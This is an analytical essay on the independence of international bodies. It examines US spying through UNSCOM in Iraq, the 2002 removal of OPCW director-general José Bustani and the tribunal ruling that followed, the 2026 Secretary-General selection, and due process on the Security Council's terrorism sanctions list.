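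Lending staff also gave governments a way to learn what the inspectors saw. In 1991 some American team leaders reported directly to Washington until Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who was UNSCOM's first chairman, stopped them. But UNSCOM briefed and debriefed its teams at an American base in Bahrain, which Blix thought unwise. Butler told Scoblic that he knew of staff from other countries who also leaked reports to their governments, and he accused Russia of shedding "crocodile tears" over American spying.

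### Radio scanning at UNSCOM's request

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected to Jordan and described how Iraq concealed its weapons. The Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard, which also protected Saddam, moved the weapons around. Ritter asked Israel for commercial radio scanners that inspectors could carry to listen in on these units, and Ekeus approved their use in 1996. The inspectors recorded coded Iraqi radio traffic and sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding.

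The recordings included warnings that inspectors were on their way and orders to hide material. Decoding took too long for a team to act on them, but UNSCOM could still learn from them how the concealment worked, which was their main use. UNSCOM also had trouble getting the results back. Gellman, in *UNSCOM colluded with US*, quotes a memo in which Ekeus complained to the director of the CIA in September 1996 that UNSCOM had carried out three of these missions since January and had been "denied access to the data".

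In March 1998 the United States took over the collection. American officials said carrying scanners had become too dangerous for the inspectors, while Ritter said Washington had pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw so it could control the results. According to TIME, agents of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency entered Iraq as members of an UNSCOM team and planted automatic devices. These sent the signals by satellite to the US National Security Agency (NSA), which decoded and translated them.

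Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that Washington gave Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, only the results it considered relevant. It kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilise Saddam's government. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA supplied partial ones, and UNSCOM could not tell what was missing. Its officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit the NSA and look at raw material.

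The secrecy had a serious purpose. Gordon Oehler, a former CIA official, told Weiner that sharing such intelligence with France, China and Russia would have ended the operation. All three sat on the Security Council, which oversaw UNSCOM, so the secrecy left them knowing less about part of UNSCOM's work than the United States, another member, did.

### Antennas in the camera relays

The other operation used UNSCOM's cameras. From 1993 UNSCOM filmed activity at Iraqi weapons plants and research centres, eventually at more than 300 sites, and inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations that American technicians built and maintained.

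Gellman (1999) reported in the *Washington Post* on 2 March that these technicians were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in the relays. The antennas picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their infantry and armoured forces. Microwaves travel in narrow beams from hilltop to hilltop and are difficult for aircraft and satellites to intercept, so a relay station near an Iraqi military link was a very good place to intercept them. The messages had almost nothing to do with forbidden weapons, and one inspector said that UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotation policy of an Iraqi army corps.

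The United States ran a secret operation alongside the one UNSCOM had approved because, an American official told Gellman, it did not want its access to depend on a multinational body that might change how it operated. The CIA therefore did not tell Ekeus or Butler. According to Gellman's sources, it did tell Duelfer, so that headquarters staff would not interfere.

Several people came close to exposing the antennas. UNSCOM technicians noticed bursts of radio signals that coincided with U-2 flights but could not trace them. UNSCOM's director of operations, a US Air Force colonel, clashed repeatedly with the engineer who had designed the relays, because the engineer disclosed so little. Washington eventually recalled the colonel. An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed coded transmissions and guessed that Americans were eavesdropping from the UN's offices. Britain intercepted the agent's report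 and asked the NSA about it in May 1997, but the NSA gave no explanation.

Ritter told Frontline that he had once found what looked like American intelligence work that Ekeus had not approved, though he would not say whether it involved the antennas. He took it to Duelfer, who advised him to "stop digging" or risk trouble with the FBI. Ritter wrote Duelfer a memo. Although he was willing to fight the CIA over control of UNSCOM's operations, he did not tell Ekeus because, he said, he was an American above all else.

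### Who admitted what

American officials had denied using intelligence connected with UNSCOM for American purposes, but they confirmed the radio scanning within days of the first newspaper reports in January 1999. They never confirmed the hidden antennas. The table draws on Lippman and Gellman, Gellman's two reports, Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, and Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999).

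| | Radio scanning | Hidden antennas |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Confirmed it and said it was meant to help UNSCOM | Declined to confirm or deny |
| Rolf Ekeus | Approved it, and said he told Security Council members in early 1997 that it might also reveal information about Saddam | Doubted the report in March 1999, condemned the operation in April |
| Richard Butler | Denied that UNSCOM had spied for the United States | Denied any knowledge |
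| Charles Duelfer | Received the part that Washington considered relevant | Did not return the reporter's calls |
| Kofi Annan, UN Secretary-General | Said through an aide that he had no knowledge of it | Denied any knowledge |

Annan's position on the scanning is harder to establish than the table suggests. Unnamed advisers told Gellman that Annan had convincing evidence of UNSCOM's part in it. The same day, the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999) rejected their account of what he believed. Some of these advisers also said Annan wanted Butler to resign, so they had a motive to make UNSCOM look bad.

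The evidence for the antennas comes from unnamed American officials and documents that Gellman did not publish. Ekeus at first thought the story impossible because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and would have noticed anything odd. But in March the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department all declined to repeat any categorical denial, although a senior official had insisted in January that the United States put nobody on UN teams as its agent. The story is probably true. If it is, the Iraqis failed to find the antennas even though they were suspicious and had physical access to the equipment.

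### The American defence

American officials argued that Iraq had made the overlap unavoidable. The units that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam, and they used the same coded frequencies for both jobs, so anyone listening for one would hear the other. One intelligence official asked TIME whether the Americans were supposed to put their fingers in their ears. UN resolutions had also asked governments to give UNSCOM information.

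This is a good defence of recording the traffic, but a weaker one of Washington's exclusive control over the recordings. UNSCOM could have received all of them and decided what was relevant, or both sides could have agreed to destroy the rest. But the Americans would have had to trust UNSCOM's staff with their decoding methods, and they were unwilling to. The defence does not cover the antennas, because the army's routine messages did not come from the units that hid weapons.

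American officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control but thought the spying was unlikely to be discovered. James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, said Iraq was a unique case because other arms control arrangements are voluntary, so UNSCOM need not be a precedent. But a body with power over unwilling states would be more like UNSCOM than like those voluntary arrangements.

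### Choosing targets

On 16 December 1998 the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, four days of air strikes to punish Iraq for obstructing inspections. UNSCOM had withdrawn its staff just beforehand. The military analyst William Arkin obtained the list of 100 targets and discussed it with almost a dozen officers and analysts. In *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (Arkin, 1999), he counted 49 targets that belonged to the regime, such as palaces, secret police offices and guard barracks, and 13 connected with chemical and biological weapons or missiles. He wrote that the folders UNSCOM had compiled to inspect particular buildings became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used.

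In a more specific example, Ritter told Frontline that bombs had hit the parts of a barracks in Tikrit where the commander and Saddam's bodyguards slept, and that nobody had known about the barracks until his team discovered it. Butler strongly doubted that the Pentagon would rely on one source for something so serious when it had so many others. Officials told TIME that the planted devices had recorded details of possible bombing targets but had helped "only moderately".

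The choice of targets shows that the planners wanted information about Saddam's guards, but not where they got it. Arkin's statement about the folders is the most direct evidence, and it depends on people he did not name. UNSCOM's work probably still contributed something, because American inspectors had walked through many of these buildings and officials acknowledged debriefing them afterwards. The United States could learn about the guards this way without scanners or hidden antennas. Any inspection thorough enough to find a concealed weapon will also show where the guards sleep, and the inspectors will still know this when they return home.

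### A new inspectorate

According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and all monitoring in October, months before the spying reports appeared. After the air strikes, it refused to discuss letting monitors back until the UN lifted sanctions. The reports therefore did not end the inspections, but they made it much harder to send the same organisation back. They gave Iraq a better excuse for refusing and strengthened Russia's case for abolishing UNSCOM. UN weapons inspectors did not work in Iraq under the Security Council's mandate again until November 2002.

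In January 1999 the Council asked Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador to the UN, to lead a review panel. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, and one was Duelfer. *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels Established* (Amorim, 1999) recommended inspections that were, if anything, more intrusive, by a body with a clearer UN identity. The body should employ its own staff wherever possible, have independent funding, and be able to draw its own conclusions from aerial and satellite pictures. It should set the specifications for its monitoring equipment, buy new technology independently and have qualified people maintain it. Its relationship with intelligence suppliers should be "one-way only", though inspectors might need to talk with them to clarify a point.

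That December the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC); France, Russia and China abstained. UNMOVIC hired its inspectors directly and drew its funding from Iraq's Oil-for-Food revenue, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*. Blix, its chairman, moved the transit base from Bahrain to Cyprus and began buying commercial satellite images. He welcomed tips from intelligence services but told them "the traffic is one way".

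### What the one-way rule can do

Blix himself did not apply the rule strictly. He told the Iraq Inquiry that his staff had probably let suppliers know whether their tips were right, although under a strict reading the suppliers would have had to wait for his reports to the Security Council. Some leakage is unavoidable, because a government that names a site and then sees inspectors go there learns something from how the host country reacts.

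The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that studies nuclear weapons programmes, argued that a strict rule against inspectors sharing information with governments would be a mistake. If inspectors tell a government what they found, it can discover which of its informants are unreliable and send better information next time. Governments also share more information when they can see that inspectors use it well. The institute proposed a controlled exchange limited to matters within the inspectors' mandate, and said that such exchanges had produced many of the inspectors' successes in the 1990s.

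Events in 2003 only partly support this argument, because feedback helps only a government that is willing to change its mind. UNMOVIC's inspectors found no stockpiles, which should have led the United States and Britain to question their sources. Blix complained to IPS that the two governments relied on defectors, listening devices and satellite pictures instead of asking why the inspectors had found nothing. After the invasion it became clear that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons years earlier.

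A one-way rule also leaves inspectors dependent on their suppliers of intelligence, who still choose what to hand over and can steer inspections towards their enemies and away from their friends. Blix told PBS that the best help he could get would be for a member state to say where Iraq kept its weapons. UNMOVIC could check such tips to some extent against commercial images, but it had no comparable way to check an intercepted conversation or an informant's story.

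The rule also would not have prevented the hidden antennas, since nobody at UNSCOM knowingly handed over the military traffic. Amorim's advice on buying and maintaining equipment addresses that danger much more directly. Employing inspectors directly reduces the risk from borrowed staff, but a UN contract cannot guarantee an inspector's loyalty. As the inspectors returned to Baghdad, Blix said he could not rule out spies on his team and would order any spies to leave it, according to a Reuters report quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy.

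The rule is most useful for preventing the arrangement UNSCOM itself had approved, in which an inspectorate gathers signals and a member state keeps most of the results. It also gives the head of an inspectorate a simple reason to refuse a powerful government's request, and staff a clear standard for reporting breaches. There is little sign that the rule won Iraq's trust. Blix thought Iraq readmitted the inspectors in 2002 mainly because American forces were gathering nearby.

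## Who can remove the head: the chemical weapons agency in 2002

An inspectorate that employs its own inspectors and keeps their findings to itself is less dependent on any one government, but a government can still try to remove the inspectorate's head. The United States did so in 2002 at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which inspects weapons stores and chemical plants to check that countries are complying with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Convention took effect in 1997 and had 145 member states by 2002.

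José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had been director-general from the start. In May 2000, a year before his first term ended, the members re-elected him by acclamation to serve until May 2005. The United States supported his re-election, and in May 2001 its representative publicly thanked him for his "tireless work". In January 2002 American diplomats asked Brazil to recall him. Brazil replied that it was satisfied with him and had no say in his future. On 28 February the Americans asked Bustani himself to resign, and he refused.

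### Two votes under different rules

In March the United States asked the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council to pass a motion of no confidence in the Director-General. The motion failed, with 17 votes for, 5 against and 18 abstentions. *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232* (Stanič, 2004) notes that the Council needs two thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, for a decision of substance. An abstention therefore hurt the motion as much as a vote against it.

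The United States then asked for a special session of the full Conference, and a third of the members agreed to hold one. On 22 April the Conference voted by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to end Bustani's appointment immediately, according to the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002). The Conference also needed a two-thirds majority, but only of members "present and voting", which excluded those who abstained.

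| | For | Against | Abstained | Votes for, as a share of all members | Votes for, as a share of votes cast | Rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council, March | 17 | 5 | 18 | 41% | 77% | Two thirds of all members |
| Conference, April | 48 | 7 | 43 | 33% | 87% | Two thirds of votes cast |

If the two bodies had swapped rules, both motions would have had the opposite result. Only a third of the membership voted to remove Bustani, and 18 of the 43 abstainers could have saved him by voting against. He had explained the effect of abstaining to foreign ministers in a letter of 2 April, reproduced in the OPCW's *Information Relevant to Item 3 of the Provisional Agenda* (2002). The abstaining governments therefore had good reason to know that they were helping to remove him, and it would be wrong to count them as his supporters.

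Every member of the European Union except France voted for removal, as did Japan, South Korea and India. No Latin American or Arab state did. Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia voted against. Thirteen delegations attended the session but do not appear in the roll call, probably because members that fall two years behind with their dues lose their vote. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002) reports that Brazilian newspapers alleged the United States had agreed to pay some members' arrears in return for support, and that an American official denied it.

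### The charges and the defence

The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, made the case for removal on the eve of the vote in *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties* (2002). He accused Bustani of overspending in 2000, mismanaging money since, treating staff arbitrarily and showing disdain for the Council, which had struggled to get accurate figures from him. The State Department said the OPCW could carry out only 55 per cent of the inspections it had planned for 2002.

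*Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports that the United States also accused Bustani of threatening punitive inspections of industrial sites in five countries that had criticised him. The United States said he had exceeded his mandate by offering OPCW inspectors for the UN's work in Iraq, over members' objections, and by seeking a larger role against chemical terrorism. An American official told Brugger that the last straw was Bustani's attempt to remove his Australian deputy, John Gee.

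Bustani answered that auditors had found no mismanagement and that the OPCW's chief financial officers had all been Americans whom Washington nominated. He blamed the deficit on a country that had failed to destroy its chemical weapons on schedule. The OPCW had budgeted for fees from inspecting that work but never received them. He attributed the later cuts in inspections to late payments and to budgets that the United States had held down. He said he could not have ordered punitive inspections because every inspection plan needed four signatures.

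The complaints about management were probably partly true. Trevor Findlay, who ran VERTIC, an independent research group on verification, called the American campaign "ham fisted" and said that unpaid American dues were partly to blame for the agency's condition. But he also thought that the agency's management and openness "leave a lot to be desired". Bustani offered to accept an independent investigation, but the United States declined, so the members voted without a neutral finding on which charges were true.

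Mahley also read out a private offer that Bustani had made to Washington on 5 April to give the deputy's post to an American of its choice if the United States made the special session unnecessary. The United States rejected the offer. The same day he made it, Bustani sent governments a paper arguing that no agency head should depend on the whims of major contributors. The offer damages his claim to have stood on principle but also supports his argument, because it shows what a head may trade away when one member can threaten his job.

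Iraq's role in Bustani's removal is the most disputed. UN weapons inspectors had not worked there for more than three years, and Bustani was trying to persuade Iraq to join the Convention, which would have obliged it to admit the OPCW's inspectors. He said this was part of his duty to seek universal membership. Some of his defenders argued that Washington wanted him gone because successful inspections would remove a reason for war. A State Department official called the idea silly. The American list of complaints included his approach to Iraq, but nothing in the public record of 2002 establishes that it was the main complaint.

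There were other possible motives. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), Bustani said that he had insisted on equal access for inspectors in every country. He also said that soon after his first election a member state he did not name had tried to make him hand over a copy of every inspection report, and that he had refused.

### What 22 per cent of the budget could buy

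The United States paid 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget. Bustani put the US share for 2002 at €12 million, of which it had paid half. An OPCW official told Brugger that Washington had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest if Bustani stayed. Hart, Kuhlau and Simon (2003), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, report that the United States also seemed willing to suspend its participation in the Convention.

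Bustani asked the delegates whether €6 million was too high a price for independence. Split equally among the other 144 members, that was about €42,000 each. But several of the other large contributors were voting with the United States, and members could expect the same threat the next year. Suspension would also have stopped inspections of the American stockpile. The United States was one of only four countries that had declared chemical weapons, and the OPCW could hardly have claimed to be ridding the world of them without those inspections.

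A large contributor could also do damage by paying late. Under its financial rules, the OPCW could spend only the cash it had in hand. Dues that arrived after December could not fund the previous year's inspections and went back to the members as a surplus. According to Bustani, the OPCW would have to return €3.6 million of its 2001 income in this way, although it had cut inspections that year for lack of money. A member that paid late could therefore cause cuts in inspections and then blame the director-general for them. Mahley answered that a responsible head matches spending to income, and a more cautious one might have planned for late payment.

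In May, after the vote, the OPCW announced that the United States had paid its dues for the year in full. The United States later voluntarily contributed $2 million to the 2003 budget. Grant and Keohane count control by funders as a form of accountability, which is reasonable when members set a budget together. But OPCW members owe their dues under the Convention, and each has one vote however much it pays. By threatening to withhold what it owed, the United States gained influence that the voting rules did not give it.

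### Judgment 2232

To make up for their immunity, many international organisations let staff take employment disputes to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency. Bustani filed a complaint there in July 2002, and the tribunal issued *Judgment No. 2232* a year later.

The OPCW argued that the judges could not hear the case because staff work under the director-general's authority, so Bustani, as director-general, was not a staff member. The judges replied that the Convention forbids the director-general, the inspectors and the other staff to take instructions from governments, which made him an international civil servant like the rest.

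The OPCW's other main argument was that the decision was political and came from its highest body. The Tribunal had once refused to review a resolution by the supreme conference of the International Telecommunication Union. But the judges distinguished general resolutions from decisions about one person's job. They held that ending an appointment early was an administrative act, even if the reasons were political and the member states had voted for it.

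They also rejected the objection that Bustani had skipped the OPCW's internal appeals. He would have had to appeal to a board created under his own authority and then wait for his successor to make the final decision.

The judges could review the Conference's vote to remove Bustani only because he had an employment relationship with the agency. *Casenote*, a commentary on the case, observes that they treated him as much as possible like an ordinary employee and said little about the constitutional role of an agency's head. A country or company that objected to an inspection could not have challenged it in the same way.

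On the substance, the judges accepted that the special session was properly called and that the Conference had broad powers over the secretariat. But they found its stated reason, a "lack of confidence", extremely vague, and said Bustani had received no procedural guarantees. They reasoned that officials would be vulnerable to pressure and political change if those who appoint a head could dismiss that head at their "unfettered discretion". They left open dismissal for grave misconduct, but only after the accused had made a defence before an independent and impartial body. In the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General Forwarding the Legal Adviser's Opinion* (2002), the agency's own legal adviser had gone further, arguing that members could not remove a head during the term at all because the Convention did not provide for it.

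The Tribunal set aside the Conference's decision. It awarded Bustani €50,000 for moral injury, €5,000 in costs, and his pay up to May 2005, minus what the OPCW had already paid him when he left. He had asked for €1 million for moral injury and promised to spend it on the OPCW's assistance to developing countries.

The ruling did not return Bustani to office. He had not asked for reinstatement, and his successor, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina, had taken over in July 2002, six days after Bustani filed his complaint. The United States was not a party to the case, so the OPCW had to pay the whole award. If Bustani earned about as much as Pfirter, his lost salary came to roughly $440,000 before allowances and deductions. The United States would have paid about $100,000 of that through its dues, a small price for replacing the head of an inspectorate. The members also did not settle how a future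 director-general could be removed. The OPCW's *Terms of Appointment of the Director-General* (2002) allowed Pfirter to resign with six months' notice but contained no procedure for dismissing him.

### "At their pleasure"

The day after the vote, Mahley told the Conference that the member states were like shareholders, the Council like a board of directors and the director-general like a chief executive, who "serves at their pleasure". Disarmament Diplomacy's *OPWC Searches For New Director-General after Bustani Dismissal* (2002) reprinted his remarks. On this view, a head whom the members cannot dismiss is not accountable to them.

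The objection is serious because a head with secure tenure could ignore the Council or run the agency badly for years. The Tribunal's exception for grave misconduct might not cover incompetence. If the agency also had troops, waiting for a four-year term to end could be disastrous.

Unlike a company, however, the OPCW inspects the members that control it. The United States had a large chemical industry and a weapons stockpile, and it was asking to dismiss Bustani, whose signature was required for inspections of both. The OPCW's members also had other means of control. They set its budget and policies, appointed its auditors, and could have declined to give Bustani a second term.

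A better procedure would have required written charges and an independent panel to investigate them before the members voted. It could also have allowed dismissal for serious incompetence, which would meet much of Mahley's objection.

The voting rule is harder to choose. Requiring two thirds of all members would have meant 97 votes in 2002, so a third of the membership could not have removed Bustani. But under that rule any 49 members could keep a bad head in office, some of them simply by not attending. A simple majority of all members, or 73 votes, would be a reasonable compromise once a panel had upheld the charges. The agency would also need a reserve large enough to replace its biggest contributor's dues for a year. Otherwise that member could threaten to stop paying while the panel was still considering the charges.

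### Blocking the next Secretary-General

Powerful states seldom need to dismiss an agency head mid-term. *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT* (2004) notes that clashes between members and agency heads usually fade, or end when the head fails to win another term or the member leaves. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the UN Secretary-General in the mid-1990s, did not get a second term. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, over the way its director-general ran it.

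Five states formally have this power over the choice of a UN Secretary-General. The Security Council recommends a candidate to the General Assembly, and that candidate needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. Since 30 July, the Council has held secret straw polls in which each member marks a candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". The tenth, on 30 November, again produced no winner. The leaked results for the leading four of the eight candidates, reported in Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*, were as follows.

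| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members among the "discourage" votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Infokava, a news site, gives Rodrigues-Birkett seven "discourage" votes instead of five. Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) also reported that only Grynspan had the necessary nine votes. However, two permanent members opposed her. Nusseibeh, a late entrant, had reduced the number of permanent members against her from three to one in ten days.

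By 4 December the Council had still not agreed on a candidate. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, said it might have to make contingency plans, and some diplomats speculated that a senior UN official could act as caretaker. The General Assembly got around an earlier deadlock in 1950. The Soviet Union refused to accept a second term for Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, so the Assembly extended his appointment by three years on its own authority.

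A permanent member of the UN Security Council that blocks a candidate for Secretary-General explains itself even less than the United States did in 2002. The United States had to make accusations that Bustani could answer, and 48 governments had to vote openly to remove him. In its straw polls, the Council does not officially disclose which permanent member objected, and that member does not have to give a reason.

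The veto can also influence a Secretary-General who hopes for a second term. Ivonne Baki, one of the trailing candidates, has proposed a single five-year term so that the Secretary-General can make difficult decisions without worrying about re-election. A single term would not remove the pressure on candidates who run another agency while seeking the job. Grossi heads the IAEA, which is in a dispute over inspections in Iran, and to become Secretary-General he needs the consent of five governments that disagree about how to handle that dispute.

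## Punishing individuals on secret evidence: the Security Council's terrorism list

People outside an international body who are harmed by its decisions cannot go to a tribunal as Bustani did. They include everyone on the Security Council's list of people and organisations associated with al-Qaeda or Islamic State. Every country must freeze their assets, stop them crossing its borders and block arms supplies to them. The Council can add a person or organisation to the list without a conviction or even a criminal charge.

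### How a name goes on the list

In the late 1990s al-Qaeda trained its members in Afghanistan under the protection of the Taliban, who ruled most of the country. On 15 October 1999 the Council adopted Resolution 1267, which demanded that the Taliban hand over Osama bin Laden and required all states to freeze Taliban funds. The resolution also created a sanctions committee made up of all 15 Council members. In December 2000 Resolution 1333 extended the freeze to bin Laden and his associates and told the committee to keep a list of them, according to a court judgment reprinted in NYU Law School's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2008* (2008).

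A government that wants someone on the list sends the name to the committee. Committee members have a fixed time to object (48 hours in the early years), and if none does, the name is added. The UN Charter obliges member states to carry out the Council's decisions even when they conflict with other treaties, so banks everywhere then have to block the person's accounts.

The committee decides by consensus, so any member can keep a name off the list. This gives people some protection before they are listed, but works against them afterwards, because any member, including the one that proposed the name, can also block its removal. The measures also stopped expiring by default. Those in Resolution 1333 would have ended after 12 months unless the Council extended them. Resolution 1390, of January 2002, set no end date and provided that after 12 months the Council would either let the measures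 continue or decide to improve them.

At first, a listed person got no hearing, could not see the evidence and had no court to appeal to. The committee gave no warning of a listing because the person could have moved their money before it was frozen. Most of the evidence came from intelligence services, and the government proposing the listing kept it. Until 2005 that government did not have to give the other committee members a written statement of its case. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states, the UN is immune in national courts, and many governments thought the UN Charter stopped their own judges from questioning a listing. A listed person could ask a government to raise the matter with the committee, but this was little use if that government had supported the listing. In 2006 the Council set up an office called the focal point to receive petitions, but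 it only passed them on to governments.

### Yassin Kadi's case

The committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in Europe, on 17 October 2001, five weeks after the September 11 attacks. The United States accused him of financing al-Qaeda through a charity, which he denied. Two days after the listing, the European Commission added his name to the EU's asset-freezing regulation. On 9 November the committee listed Al Barakaat International Foundation, based in Stockholm, and the Commission added it to the regulation within three days.

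Kadi and Al Barakaat could not sue the Security Council, so they challenged the EU regulation that carried out its decision. They lost in September 2005. The EU's lower court ruled that it could review such a regulation only against jus cogens, the few rules of international law that bind everyone without exception, such as the ban on torture.

On 3 September 2008 the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed that decision in *Yassin Abdullah Kadi and Al Barakaat International Foundation v Council*. The judges said they had no power to review the Council's resolution, even against jus cogens. But the regulation was an EU law, and every EU law must respect fundamental rights. Under the EU's treaties, an international agreement cannot override those rights, and the UN Charter lets each member choose how to implement a resolution. Annulling the regulation would therefore not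 affect the resolution's standing in international law.

The court annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi and Al Barakaat because the EU had never told them what the evidence against them was, and its rules contained no procedure for doing so or for hearing them. As a result, they could not defend themselves, and the court could not check whether the freeze was lawful. The judges accepted that the EU did not have to give reasons or a hearing before the first freeze, since a warning would have defeated its purpose, and that security could justify withholding some material even later. They also accepted that freezing the assets of suspected terrorist financiers was not in itself disproportionate. They left the regulation in force against the two for three months so that the EU could correct the fault.

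The distinction between the resolution and the regulation is partly artificial. The EU had copied the committee's list without examining it, so a judgment that the EU had no adequate basis for freezing Kadi's assets implied that the committee might not have had one either. The distinction still limited the judgment's effect to the EU, which then included 27 of the UN's 192 members, and Kadi's assets stayed frozen everywhere else.

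The Commission obtained a short summary of the committee's reasons for listing Kadi, sent it to him, received his reply and kept him on the EU's list in November 2008. He sued again and won in the lower court in September 2010. The Commission, the EU's member governments and Britain appealed. The committee removed him from its list on 5 October 2012, almost eleven years after adding him. The European Court of Justice dismissed the appeals on 18 July 2013.

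The 2013 judgment required the EU to have solid facts supporting at least one of its reasons for listing a person. The EU may keep evidence from the person for security reasons, but it must show that evidence to the judges, who decide how much the person needs to know. If it doesn't, they decide the case without that evidence. Most of the allegations against Kadi were specific enough for him to answer, but the EU had no evidence to rebut his answers. The government that had proposed listing him held the file, and the EU had frozen his assets for years without seeing it.

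### Did the court weaken the sanctions?

The main objection to the *Kadi* judgments extends the one-enforcer argument to courts. A freeze works only if everyone applies it. If European judges can unfreeze an account, the money can move through Europe, and courts in other regions can claim the same right. Some of those courts may be less independent and more willing to shield a government's friends. Judges in one region also see little of the intelligence, so they may annul a justified listing because another country will not share what it knows.

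Supporters of the judgments reply that the Council improved its procedures because it feared losing Europe's cooperation. Lang (2021), in *Non Judicial Adjudication in International Law*, writes that the Council "grudgingly" created an Ombudsperson to examine petitions for removal, in response to the 2008 judgment and to save the sanctions. The timing supports this account. The Council created the office in December 2009, fifteen months after the judgment. In September 2010 the lower court pointed out that a listed person still needed the committee's unanimous consent to be removed from the list. Nine months later the Council changed that rule.

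European judges were probably only one cause of the Council's reforms. In June 2008, before the judgment, the Council had ordered the committee to publish summaries of its reasons and review every name, although the court's adviser had already recommended in January that Kadi should win. National courts also applied pressure. In January 2010, for example, the UK Supreme Court struck down British orders that carried out UN freezes. But the Council is unlikely to have gone as far without a real threat that a large part of the world's banking system would stop complying.

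The feared collapse did not happen. The three-month delay prevented an immediate gap in the freeze, and EU countries continued to apply the list to other people. The committee still adds names to it. According to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends One Entry* (2026), it listed Hamidah Nabaggala, a Ugandan woman, in March 2026 for mediating in the financing of Islamic State in Central Africa. In July it changed the date of birth in her entry by seven years. Banks match customers against such details, so an error can lead them to freeze the wrong person's account.

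### The Ombudsperson and the 60-day rule

The Ombudsperson is an independent official who investigates a petition and recommends whether the name should stay on the list. The Ombudsperson first spends several months gathering information from governments, then questions the petitioner, in person if possible, and sends the committee a confidential report.

Since June 2011, a name has stayed on the list if the Ombudsperson recommends keeping it. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 members agree to keep it or one of them refers the question to the full Security Council. The freeze continues while the Council decides. One member can therefore no longer keep a name on the list merely by objecting in the committee, though a permanent member could try to use its veto if the question reached the Council.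 No member referred a case to the Council in the first ten years of the rule.

The dates of five recent petitions show the rule's effect. They come from the UN Security Council's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) and *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025).

| Petition | Committee received it | Ombudsperson presented the report | Outcome | Days from presentation to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
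| 106 | 26 May 2023 | 5 July 2024 | Kept | 0 |
| 107 | 23 June 2023 | 21 June 2024 | Removed | 63 |
| 108 | 21 September 2023 | 7 October 2024 | Kept | 0 |
| 109 | 28 December 2023 | 23 December 2024 | Removed | 60 |
| 111 | 12 February 2024 | 7 March 2025 | Kept | 0 |

All three refusals came on the day of the presentation, while both removals took about two months. This is consistent with the committee letting the 60 days run out instead of voting for removal. Governments may find that easier, because none of them has to approve the release of a terrorism suspect's money. Each petition took 12 to 15 months in total, which is slow for someone with a frozen bank account but much faster than Kadi's eleven years.

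By 28 March 2025 the committee had decided 105 petitions that went through the whole process. It granted 72 of them, or 69 per cent, and refused 33. As a result, 67 people and 28 organisations came off the list.

The 69 per cent figure does not mean that 69 per cent of the listings were mistakes, because people with strong cases are more likely to petition and the Ombudsperson asks whether there is enough reason to keep someone on the list now. So a former member of al-Qaeda who has left the group can succeed. Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia who was then the Ombudsperson, wrote in the UN Security Council report of 2024 that the office does not review the original decision to list someone. But he added that the evidence may turn out never to have shown a link to al-Qaeda or Islamic State, because the committee hears only from governments when it lists someone.

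Few people use the procedure. The office had accepted only 112 petitions by March 2025, and Malanjum thought many listed people did not know it existed. The committee also reviews names itself, but removal can be very slow without a petitioner. In May 2026 it removed Hassan Ghul, an al-Qaeda courier who had reportedly died in a drone strike in October 2012, according to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026). A review in 2021 had left him on the list.

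### Who sees the secret evidence

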